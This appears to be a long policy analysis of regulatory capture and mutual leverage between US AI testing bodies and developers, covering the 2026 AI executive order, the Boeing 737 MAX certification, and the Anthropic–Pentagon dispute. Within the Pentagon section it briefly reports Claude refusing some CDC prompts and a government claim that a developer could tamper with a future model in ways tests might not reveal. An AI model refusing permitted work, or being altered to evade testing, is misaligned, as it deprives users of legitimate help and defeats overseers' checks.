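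The study suggests caution about banning former employees of AI companies from the centre, as the White House in effect did with one director, although nursing-home inspectors differ greatly from AI evaluators, who can probably multiply their salary by joining a developer. Hiring from a developer can even reduce the developer's influence, since an agency with its own expert has less need to ask the company how its model works. To test whether the prospect of a job at a developer makes evaluators more lenient, a researcher could compare those who later joined one with colleagues who tested the same models and stayed. If the leavers had been more lenient in their last year, that would suggest capture. The centre may be too small for the comparison to show much, and the records are not public.

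Companies can also capture a joint body by drafting its standards. The Accord's signatories have promised to develop standards together, and the first draft of the Accord reportedly came from Mark Zuckerberg. Participation alone is weak evidence of capture, because drafting benefits from the companies' knowledge of which controls are feasible. Stronger evidence would be standards that match what the signatories already do, or that cost an outsider far more to meet than they cost the drafters. If the drafts are public, researchers can also trace a deleted requirement to the company that objected to it.

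Capture can make standards too strict as well as too lax. In the kind Stigler described, firms use regulation to keep competitors out, and an expensive compulsory audit could shut out a small AI developer in this way. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite case corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced against the public interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that other groups that feel threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, might also try to sway a central AI regulator. Watching only the developers could therefore miss some attempts at capture.

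The fourth channel is a shared outlook, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials come to share the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, often because they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, or meet them every week. Officials captured in this way have nothing to hide, because they sincerely believe that what is good for the companies is good for the country.

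David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, and Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI policy adviser, were both venture capitalists. The Associated Press notes that their expertise was in technology investing, not in evaluating models. Both stepped down in 2026, though Sacks now sits on the president's technology advisory council. Investors could be expected to share the industry's outlook, but a president who wanted light regulation might also have picked them because they already agreed with him. One sign of cultural capture would be officials taking the industry's side before any company asks them to. Another would be officials accepting an argument from a developer after rejecting it from a consumer group.

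Finally, companies may choose and drop their own evaluators. This channel matters most under the Accord, whose auditors depend on the developers that hire them. Signs of capture would include developers changing evaluators after bad reports, or contracts covering fewer risks at each renewal. An evaluator might also judge its clients' models more leniently than other companies' models. Outsiders can check this only if developers disclose whom they hired, what they asked for and why a contract ended, none of which the Accord requires.

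### What experts and recent studies report

The most systematic attempt to find out which channels AI companies use is a set of 17 interviews from January and February 2024. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, spoke to people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. These are the channels that came up most often:

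| Channel | In plain words | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in official procedures | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' admiration | 7 |
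| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The study included the revolving door as a mechanism of capture, but it was not among the six that experts named most often. Most experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, rather than to the barriers against newcomers that Stigler described. One cited companies trying to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. Yet most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

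These numbers measure what experts believe, not how often companies use a channel or whether it works. The interviewer showed the experts a table of mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, so some might not have thought of academic capture on their own. The researchers left bribes and private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States. A company's threat to stop sharing models would therefore be easy to miss in these results, even if experts worried about it.

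Lobbying is better documented. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023, with 85 per cent of them hired by industry. Companies were clearly trying hard, but the count doesn't measure what their spending achieved, and some of them were lobbying against each other.

The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the word capture more freely and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the most common narratives the researchers found were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape". They also found former policymakers who went on to advise or work for major AI companies, large political donations,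 and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers.

This is useful evidence, beyond the views of 17 experts, that the channels exist, but it is weaker evidence of their effect. A government might relax a rule after a donation because of the donation, or because it had always disliked the rule. Evidence on staff moves is similarly weak in other industries. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, critics of the revolving door have relied largely on anecdotes, although researchers have begun to collect data. For AI evaluators, there still seems to be little evidence besides press reports.

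### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a much better documented case. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the aircraft as safe two years before the second crash.

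Congress had told the FAA to delegate some certification work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains in its report on the crashes. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing continued to pay them. The advantage of this arrangement is that the people who build an aircraft know it best, and the FAA could never have employed enough engineers to check everything.

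Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, and the pilots could not regain control.

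A House of Representatives committee investigated for 18 months and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), documents four cases in which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests:

- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Minutes of their meeting warned that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
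- In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, which is what later happened in both crashes. Boeing did not deal with the concerns properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.
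- In 2017 and 2018, Boeing delivered aircraft knowing that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work. A representative who knew about this did not tell the FAA either.

The committee acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and saw this as a reason to create one. The representatives may also have been afraid. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

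The FAA also failed in ways that had little to do with the representatives. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, for instance on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft FAA survey from early 2020, 49 per cent of the employees who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

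The committee blamed design errors, management failures and "grossly insufficient oversight", and attributed the last to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it may have some political bias, but many of its most damaging details come from Boeing's own emails and minutes. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, replied that this was the problem, because the aircraft "was compliant and not safe".

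The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than China and the EU, and let it fly again in November 2020. DeFazio and Larsen (2020), the leaders on aviation in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, had asked the agency to publish the data behind that decision. A bill to reform certification was before their committee by September, according to the committee's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020). Congress passed a version in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and requires the FAA to approve those of their employees who act on its behalf. Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, presumably because the agency could not do it all alone.

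Like Boeing's representatives, the Accord's internal teams will check their own colleagues' work. Their position is worse in one respect, because they report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA. The Super Intelligence Force could monitor pressure on these teams at little cost by adapting Boeing's survey and asking members, anonymously, whether anyone has pressed them to approve something.

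### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too easily. They set out three things that a claim of capture should do:

1. Define the public interest in a way that others can dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

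Stigler had suggested inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. But almost every regulation benefits someone, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find them. In 1992, for example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust limits once they had met them. He presumed that they liked the limits because newcomers would find them expensive. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules might equally have survived through inertia or public support.

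Even a document from the industry may be weaker evidence of capture than it seems. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it only shows what Olney expected.

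Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. A weakly captured testing centre could still be worth having if it found flaws that developers then fixed.

Boeing's case meets the standard better than most. The public interest is clear enough, since the FAA's job is to keep passengers safe. The FAA managers who overruled their own experts moved decisions in Boeing's favour, and the committee says they did so at Boeing's behest. The 2013 minutes also show intent, but they are better evidence of concealment than of capture, because a company has less need to deceive its regulator about a new system if the regulator is already on its side.

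Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases, which is a serious drawback when it is applied to a joint body that works in secret. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency helps the firm only by saying nothing, and the firm can reward that silence with a job offer years later. Cultural capture is even harder to prove, because under Carpenter and Moss's standard it counts only if companies deliberately set out to shape what officials think. A lack of proof should therefore be less reassuring about a classified testing programme than about an agency that publishes its files.

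### Applying the standard to the US testing centre

The most obvious possible case of capture at the testing centre is the halt to its public reports in June 2026, but calling it capture requires a definition of the public interest. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, that an ordinary agency's statute could supply one. But no statute establishes the centre, and people disagree about what AI regulation is for. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals. A narrower definition is easier to defend: the public should be able to learn what government tests find, unless publishing it would help an attacker. The administration's AI Action Plan comes close to this position, at least for Chinese models.

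By this definition, policy moved away from the public interest, because the halt also covered comparisons that would not have helped an attacker. It is much less clear that policy moved towards the industry's interest. The halt protects American developers from future embarrassing reports, but the centre's most prominent recent report was on a Chinese competitor. American companies had little reason to want reports on Chinese competitors stopped.

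The public record does not support the third step. The instruction came from the White House, and there is no public evidence that a company asked for it. OpenAI had lobbied for more money for the centre. Lobbying for funding might win a tester's goodwill, but a company that wanted the centre to disappear would be unlikely to do it.

Two other decisions in 2026 make a useful comparison: the shortening of the review period from the draft of the June executive order to the final version, and the Accord.

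| Decision | Did policy move away from the public interest? | Did it move towards the industry's? | Did the industry intend and cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to the centre's public reports | Yes, where secrecy was not needed | Unclear | No public evidence |
| Review period cut from 90 to 30 days | Probably, if testers need the time | Yes, developers can release sooner | Unclear; the White House had worried about competitiveness |
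| The Accord | Hard to say, as there was no stricter plan to replace | Yes, if it made a law less likely | Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it; its effect on policy is uncertain |

The Accord has the best evidence of industry action, but its evidence of a shift is the weakest because Trump had opposed regulation before Zuckerberg wrote anything. The shorter review period may be the most promising case for a researcher. The change is easy to measure and clearly suits developers, so what remains is to find out who asked for it. Records of the companies' contacts with the White House between the two versions could show this, and Congress has the power to demand them.

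## Company leverage: the threat to withdraw cooperation

A testing unit may keep quiet about a dangerous finding because it needs access to the developer's next model, even if the developer hasn't captured the unit by offering its staff jobs or winning them over to the company's view. The developer's freedom to stop cooperating may be enough to keep the unit silent, and every developer with an American testing agreement has that freedom.

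### Hold-up

Economists call this problem hold-up. One party makes an investment that is worth little outside the relationship, and the other then demands better terms. Suppose a supplier builds a factory to stamp doors that fit only one carmaker's cars. Before building it, the supplier could have refused a low price and made something else. Once the factory is built, the carmaker can cut the price, and the supplier will probably accept if closing would cost it more. The economist Oliver Williamson used this problem to explain why firms often buy their suppliers or sign long contracts with them.

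A government testing unit can get into the same position:

1. The unit agrees with a few developers that they will send it unreleased models. It could still spend its money on something else.
2. It hires people who know these models, writes software to run its tests on them, and builds secure facilities to hold them.
3. Much of this is now worth little without the models. A secure facility could hold another company's model, but only a handful of companies build models this advanced.
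4. A developer asks for changes. It might want the unit to drop a test, accept the model ten days before release instead of thirty, or let the company approve the report. The unit will be tempted to agree as long as the access it keeps is better than none.

The most a developer can extract is what economists call the quasi-rent, the difference between what an investment is worth in its present use and in its next best one. If a set of tests is worth $5 million a year with the developer's cooperation and $1 million without it, the developer can demand concessions worth up to $4 million a year before the joint body would do better to walk away.

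Testers may also depend on the developer's explanations. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. A developer could weaken such a test by sending fewer engineers. The official thought the government was now ready to test a model without this help. That would reduce the companies' leverage, but the government would still need them to provide the model.

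In a hold-up, a company threatens to withdraw cooperation over the terms of the testing itself. Refusing to submit its next model until the Commerce Department relaxed an export rule would be hostage-taking, because the demand is unrelated to those terms.

Williamson's 1983 article *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange* also argues that a hostage given willingly can make a promise believable. If the carmaker paid for part of the door factory, it would lose money by cancelling its orders, so the supplier would have a reason to trust it and build. But whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it, so a good hostage is worth much more to the giver than to the holder. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally has to send one as a hostage. Williamson advises sending the ugly one, because the other side is less likely to want to keep her.

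By this reasoning, a developer's model weights would make a poor hostage, since a government could find many other uses for them. The developer's reputation might make a better one. The developer could agree that if it left the arrangement or sent a model late, the testing centre would announce this along with the developer's explanation. The announcement could hurt the developer, but the centre would gain little by making it without cause. NIST has not announced any such clause.

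### The cost of publishing

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how the fear of losing access can keep a tester silent. Publishing a critical finding is worth 10 to the tester, and future access to the company's models is worth 40. If publication brings a 30 per cent chance that the company will withdraw, the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12. This is more than 10, so the tester stays silent. If a law guarantees access and the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected loss is only 2 and the tester publishes. (The chance doesn't fall to zero, because a company could still go to court or send the model late.)

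The tester should publish whenever the chance of withdrawal is below 10/40, or 25 per cent. If the tester grows more dependent on the company, so that access is worth 100, this limit falls to 10 per cent. A tester that invests heavily in one company's models could therefore publish less even if the company is no more hostile than before.

A company's leverage depends on how likely the tester thinks it is to leave, and the tester could be wrong. A company that has never thought of leaving may benefit from a tester's mistaken fear that it will, and a remark by one of its lawyers might be enough to move the tester's estimate from 20 to 30 per cent. Past behaviour should also affect the estimate. Anthropic kept cooperating after the American and British institutes published their critical report on Claude in 2024, which is a reason to lower the estimate, at least for Anthropic.

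The value of 40 also depends on what the tester will do when it faces the same choice with the next model. Suppose 25 of the 40 comes from reports it hopes to publish later. If it expects to stay silent then too, access is worth only 15, the expected loss is 4.5, and it should publish now. If a tester always waits for a safer moment, its access is worth much less to the public than it assumes. Its managers may still prefer to wait, since the unit's budget and their jobs depend on having models to test.

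### Influence without a threat

Companies can also influence a government that doesn't need their models for testing. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that market economies automatically punish governments for policies business dislikes. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, firms invest less and people lose their jobs. The firms don't have to coordinate or intend to punish anyone. Politicians expect voters to blame them for the lost jobs, so they may drop a proposal before any company objects.

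Political scientists call this leverage structural power, as opposed to the power companies get from lobbying and donations. It is hard to measure because it leaves little evidence. A minister who never proposes a rule may fear losing investment or may think the rule is a bad idea.

Structural power cannot fully explain policy, because governments sometimes pass rules that business hates. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper attributed some of the variation in business influence to how closely the public follows an issue. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and politicians mostly deferred to company managers, who knew the subject and had strong views on it. When the public starts following an issue, politicians can win or lose votes over it, and the managers' expertise and lobbying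 count for less.

### The order that Trump withdrew

In May 2026, the White House withdrew an executive order on AI hours before President Trump was due to sign it. Much of the reporting on this relies on anonymous sources.

Trump was to sign the order on 21 May with AI executives present, but that morning he said he had postponed it because he did not like parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the draft, under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump signed the order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, and the version the White House published gives 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive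 Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found only one other notable change, which was that agencies must also consult the commerce secretary.

Reports of what happened behind the scenes rely mostly on unnamed sources. According to these reports, David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March, called the president on the morning of the ceremony without warning White House staff. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it.

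The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is disputed. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called a similar report in the Washington Post false. He said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said Zuckerberg's conversation came afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*. enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays an account from one of the Post's sources that partly fits these denials. According to that source, Trump postponed the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, and then told his staff the order could not go ahead. The two men might therefore have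 had no part in the postponement but still have helped to prolong it.

Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* summarises the objections that the Post reported, along with the officials' replies:

- Companies would feel compelled to wait for government clearance, whatever the order said about being voluntary. The draft already ruled out a mandatory licence.
- The review could delay even small updates to existing models. Officials said that it would not cover them.
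- A future administration could use the system against the industry. Officials answered that this order would not bind a future administration anyway.

The last reply is weaker than it sounds. A future president could ignore the order, but would also find it easier to make an existing review compulsory than to create a new one.

Industry pressure was probably not the only reason for the delay. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Axios' sources also questioned why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding software flaws, and whether the 90 days would stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. Kahn describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should lead the testing.

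The order returned within two weeks. According to the officials and other unnamed people cited in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides persuaded Trump that the government could not put off a framework indefinitely, and executives at several of the largest AI firms made the same argument. After a White House meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone, Trump approved the order because he felt there was enough industry support for a 30-day window.

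### What the companies gained

The companies seem to have got most of the cut they wanted. Some had preferred a period such as 14 days, according to two sources in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026), and the final order cut the period from 90 days to 30. This is better evidence of industry influence than the timing alone, though it doesn't show which company's request mattered.

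None of these reports mentions a company threatening to stop sharing its models. In a voluntary scheme, a company may not need to make that threat, because officials who want developers to join have to offer terms that developers will accept. WIRED's account suggests that Trump was waiting for this kind of support. But The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* relays an unnamed senior official's statement to Politico that all the companies had already agreed to abide by the earlier version. If so, the government could have had its 90 days, and Sacks's access to the president mattered more than any fear that companies would stay away. Trump's explanation, that America might lose its lead over China because of the order, fits Lindblom's argument better than it fits hold-up.

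The industry was also divided. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary vetting. Anthropic was already keeping its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, so a waiting period would probably have hurt it less than a rival in a hurry to release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that a developer that takes part in a 90-day review releases its model later than one that doesn't. This gives even a company that supports testing a reason to ask for a shorter review, unless its competitors have to wait too.

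The testers may have lost less than the change from 90 days to 30 suggests. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models under review at once with a 90-day window, and two with a 30-day window. Without more staff, testers might have spent much of the longer period on other models. Still, the shorter window rules out tests that need more than a month and leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

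CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that Sacks, posting on X, called the shorter window "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. He also said that the order would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", but the text leaves the threshold to the agencies. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document.

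Both views are compatible with Culpepper's argument. Government testing of powerful models had become a public issue. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him that week to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The order's opponents could delay it but not stop it. The number of days was a technical detail that few voters followed, and the companies got most of what they had asked for on it. One order is too little evidence to confirm the theory, especially as some large developers wanted the review.

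A similar episode may have followed in September. According to *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia separately called the White House, and a proposed federal oversight body then disappeared. The report is weak evidence because it appeared on an investment site. Even if the order of events is right, the proposal might have failed without the calls.

### Threats to leave and refused access

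In May 2023, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He said there were technical limits to what the company could do, and objected that the draft might classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Within days, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

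The threat was not very credible, because carrying it out would have meant giving up a large market. As OpenAI had wanted, the final law did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, so Altman's remark may have made no difference. OpenAI later signed the European code of practice.

A company loses much less by refusing to give a testing unit access to its models. In April 2024, Politico reported that the British institute had still not been able to test the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before release, months after companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not go through separate checks in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,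 said that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to put into practice. Anthropic gave the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June.

Clegg had a reasonable point, since a dozen national testers could easily ask for the same model in the same week. But Meta is still not among the five developers with announced American testing agreements. Its Llama models were open-weight, so any government could test them after release, though by then Meta could no longer take them back.

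Neither case involved a company punishing a tester for publishing a critical finding. There seems to be no public example of this, although a tester that gave in to a private threat probably would not announce it.

### What a company loses by leaving

Withdrawing also carries risks for the company. Its reputation might suffer, particularly if most voters want governments to test AI. A business customer might ask why the company no longer lets experts look at its models, and members of Congress might call its chief executive to a hearing. Rivals might be angry if they feared that its exit would bring regulation on all of them. Nuclear operators have more reason to worry about one another, because an accident at one plant can threaten the whole industry.

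A company can cooperate less without leaving the joint body. It can send a model a week later than usual, withhold the version without safeguards, or answer questions slowly. Each of these makes the tests worse, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. So although the risk to its reputation is a good deterrent to leaving openly, it does little to stop a company from gradually reducing access.

Classified threat information is harder to replace, though a developer might still get some of it through a defence contract or the government's cybersecurity clearinghouse. A developer would lose more by withdrawing if the government shared this information only with developers that gave testers full access, but officials would then have to withhold useful warnings from a company whose models hackers may be trying to steal.

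The evidence is mixed on whether taking part in testing gives a company more influence over later rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both had testing agreements, and both discussed the May order with the White House while officials were still working on it. Anthropic publicly welcomed the final version and offered to help carry it out. But Meta had no announced testing agreement and had refused the European code, and Gold reported that Zuckerberg still shaped the White House Accord. A company as large as Meta can apparently help write the next set of promises without first letting the government test its models. A smaller developer probably has more to lose by withdrawing, because testing may be its main way of getting officials to listen.

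## Government leverage: companies' dependence on the state

A government that tests a developer's unreleased model may also buy the developer's products, license its exports and prosecute it. The testers may only want to find flaws, but the developer can't control who else reads the results, or what another department does if the developer turns down a request. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using them.

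### What companies fear

Companies worry that officials will use their safety disclosures against them. A developer that reports how its agent broke into someone else's network may also have described a crime. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its testing practices, and that OpenAI called the suit unfair. Even if the suit used nothing that OpenAI had told federal testers, lawyers at other developers may well have seen it as a reason to put less in writing.

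The NSA, which has the main role in cyber testing under the June 2026 order, both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, its developer will normally want the flaw fixed, but a spy agency may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. A developer that submits such a model for testing may therefore also be giving an intelligence service a new way to find flaws it can exploit.

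Trade secrets could also reach competitors. One of the "trusted partners" that receive a model early under the June order might compete with the developer in another market. Officials also move to AI companies. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Such moves are legal, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's secrets without authority, but a former official who joins a developer may still remember what a rival's next model could do.

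A voluntary measure can become a condition of doing business. NIST published its cybersecurity framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance, and in May 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. The government could probably do something similar with the Accord by buying AI only from companies that have hired an external auditor. A company that had signed because it was free to leave would then lose its government customers if it left.

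Companies also fear that the government will punish them in one field for resisting it in another. A chipmaker that criticised a safety standard might wait longer for an export licence, and would struggle to prove that the two were connected. In Anthropic's case, officials announced such a connection.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans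 and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see the military's prompts. The Pentagon had nevertheless given the company a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in place.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help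 the military switch to another supplier.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

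In an order to the agencies at 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

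The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought the two sides were "very close".

The phase-out was uneven. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off Claude within days, and in a memo of 5 March the Pentagon gave the military 180 days to remove it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. But in April the White House was discussing how to collaborate on Anthropic's Mythos model, and the NSA had reportedly begun using it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military also relied on Anthropic's models in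 the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Who should decide on lawful military use

The government's main argument is about who has the authority to decide how the military fights. The armed forces answer to an elected president and operate under laws passed by Congress, while Anthropic's executives answer to its shareholders. Voters can press Congress to change a law that permits too much surveillance, but they have no comparable way to overrule a company's usage policy. The Pentagon saw no reason to treat a software company differently from a jet engine maker, which does not choose the air force's missions.

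Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack could hardly wait for a software supplier to return a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

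The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would follow instructions. The model had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an Anthropic executive had questioned its use in an operation. Michael later told CNBC that contractors were another reason. Many of them develop weapons, which he said Anthropic's terms prohibited, so a contractor that built Claude into its work might be unable to deliver what the military had ordered.

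Anthropic had answers to most of these points. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it or switch it off, and the government eventually stopped claiming otherwise. It argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with a future version and that tests might not reveal this.

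OpenAI's account of its Pentagon contracts also weakens the government's argument. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says the contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepts such limits from another supplier. OpenAI's wording may leave more room for exceptions, and Amodei, in a leaked internal memo, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". But the difference in treatment makes it harder to believe that the limits alone made Anthropic a security risk.

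The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons that contractors build, but a poor reason to stop the Treasury or a boot manufacturer from using Claude. Ending the contract over its terms would have been ordinary bargaining, but threatening Anthropic's business with other agencies and private companies was hostage-taking, because that business had nothing to do with the disputed terms. Hegseth instead cast technology companies as the hostage-takers, writing that American troops would never be "held hostage" by them.

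### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
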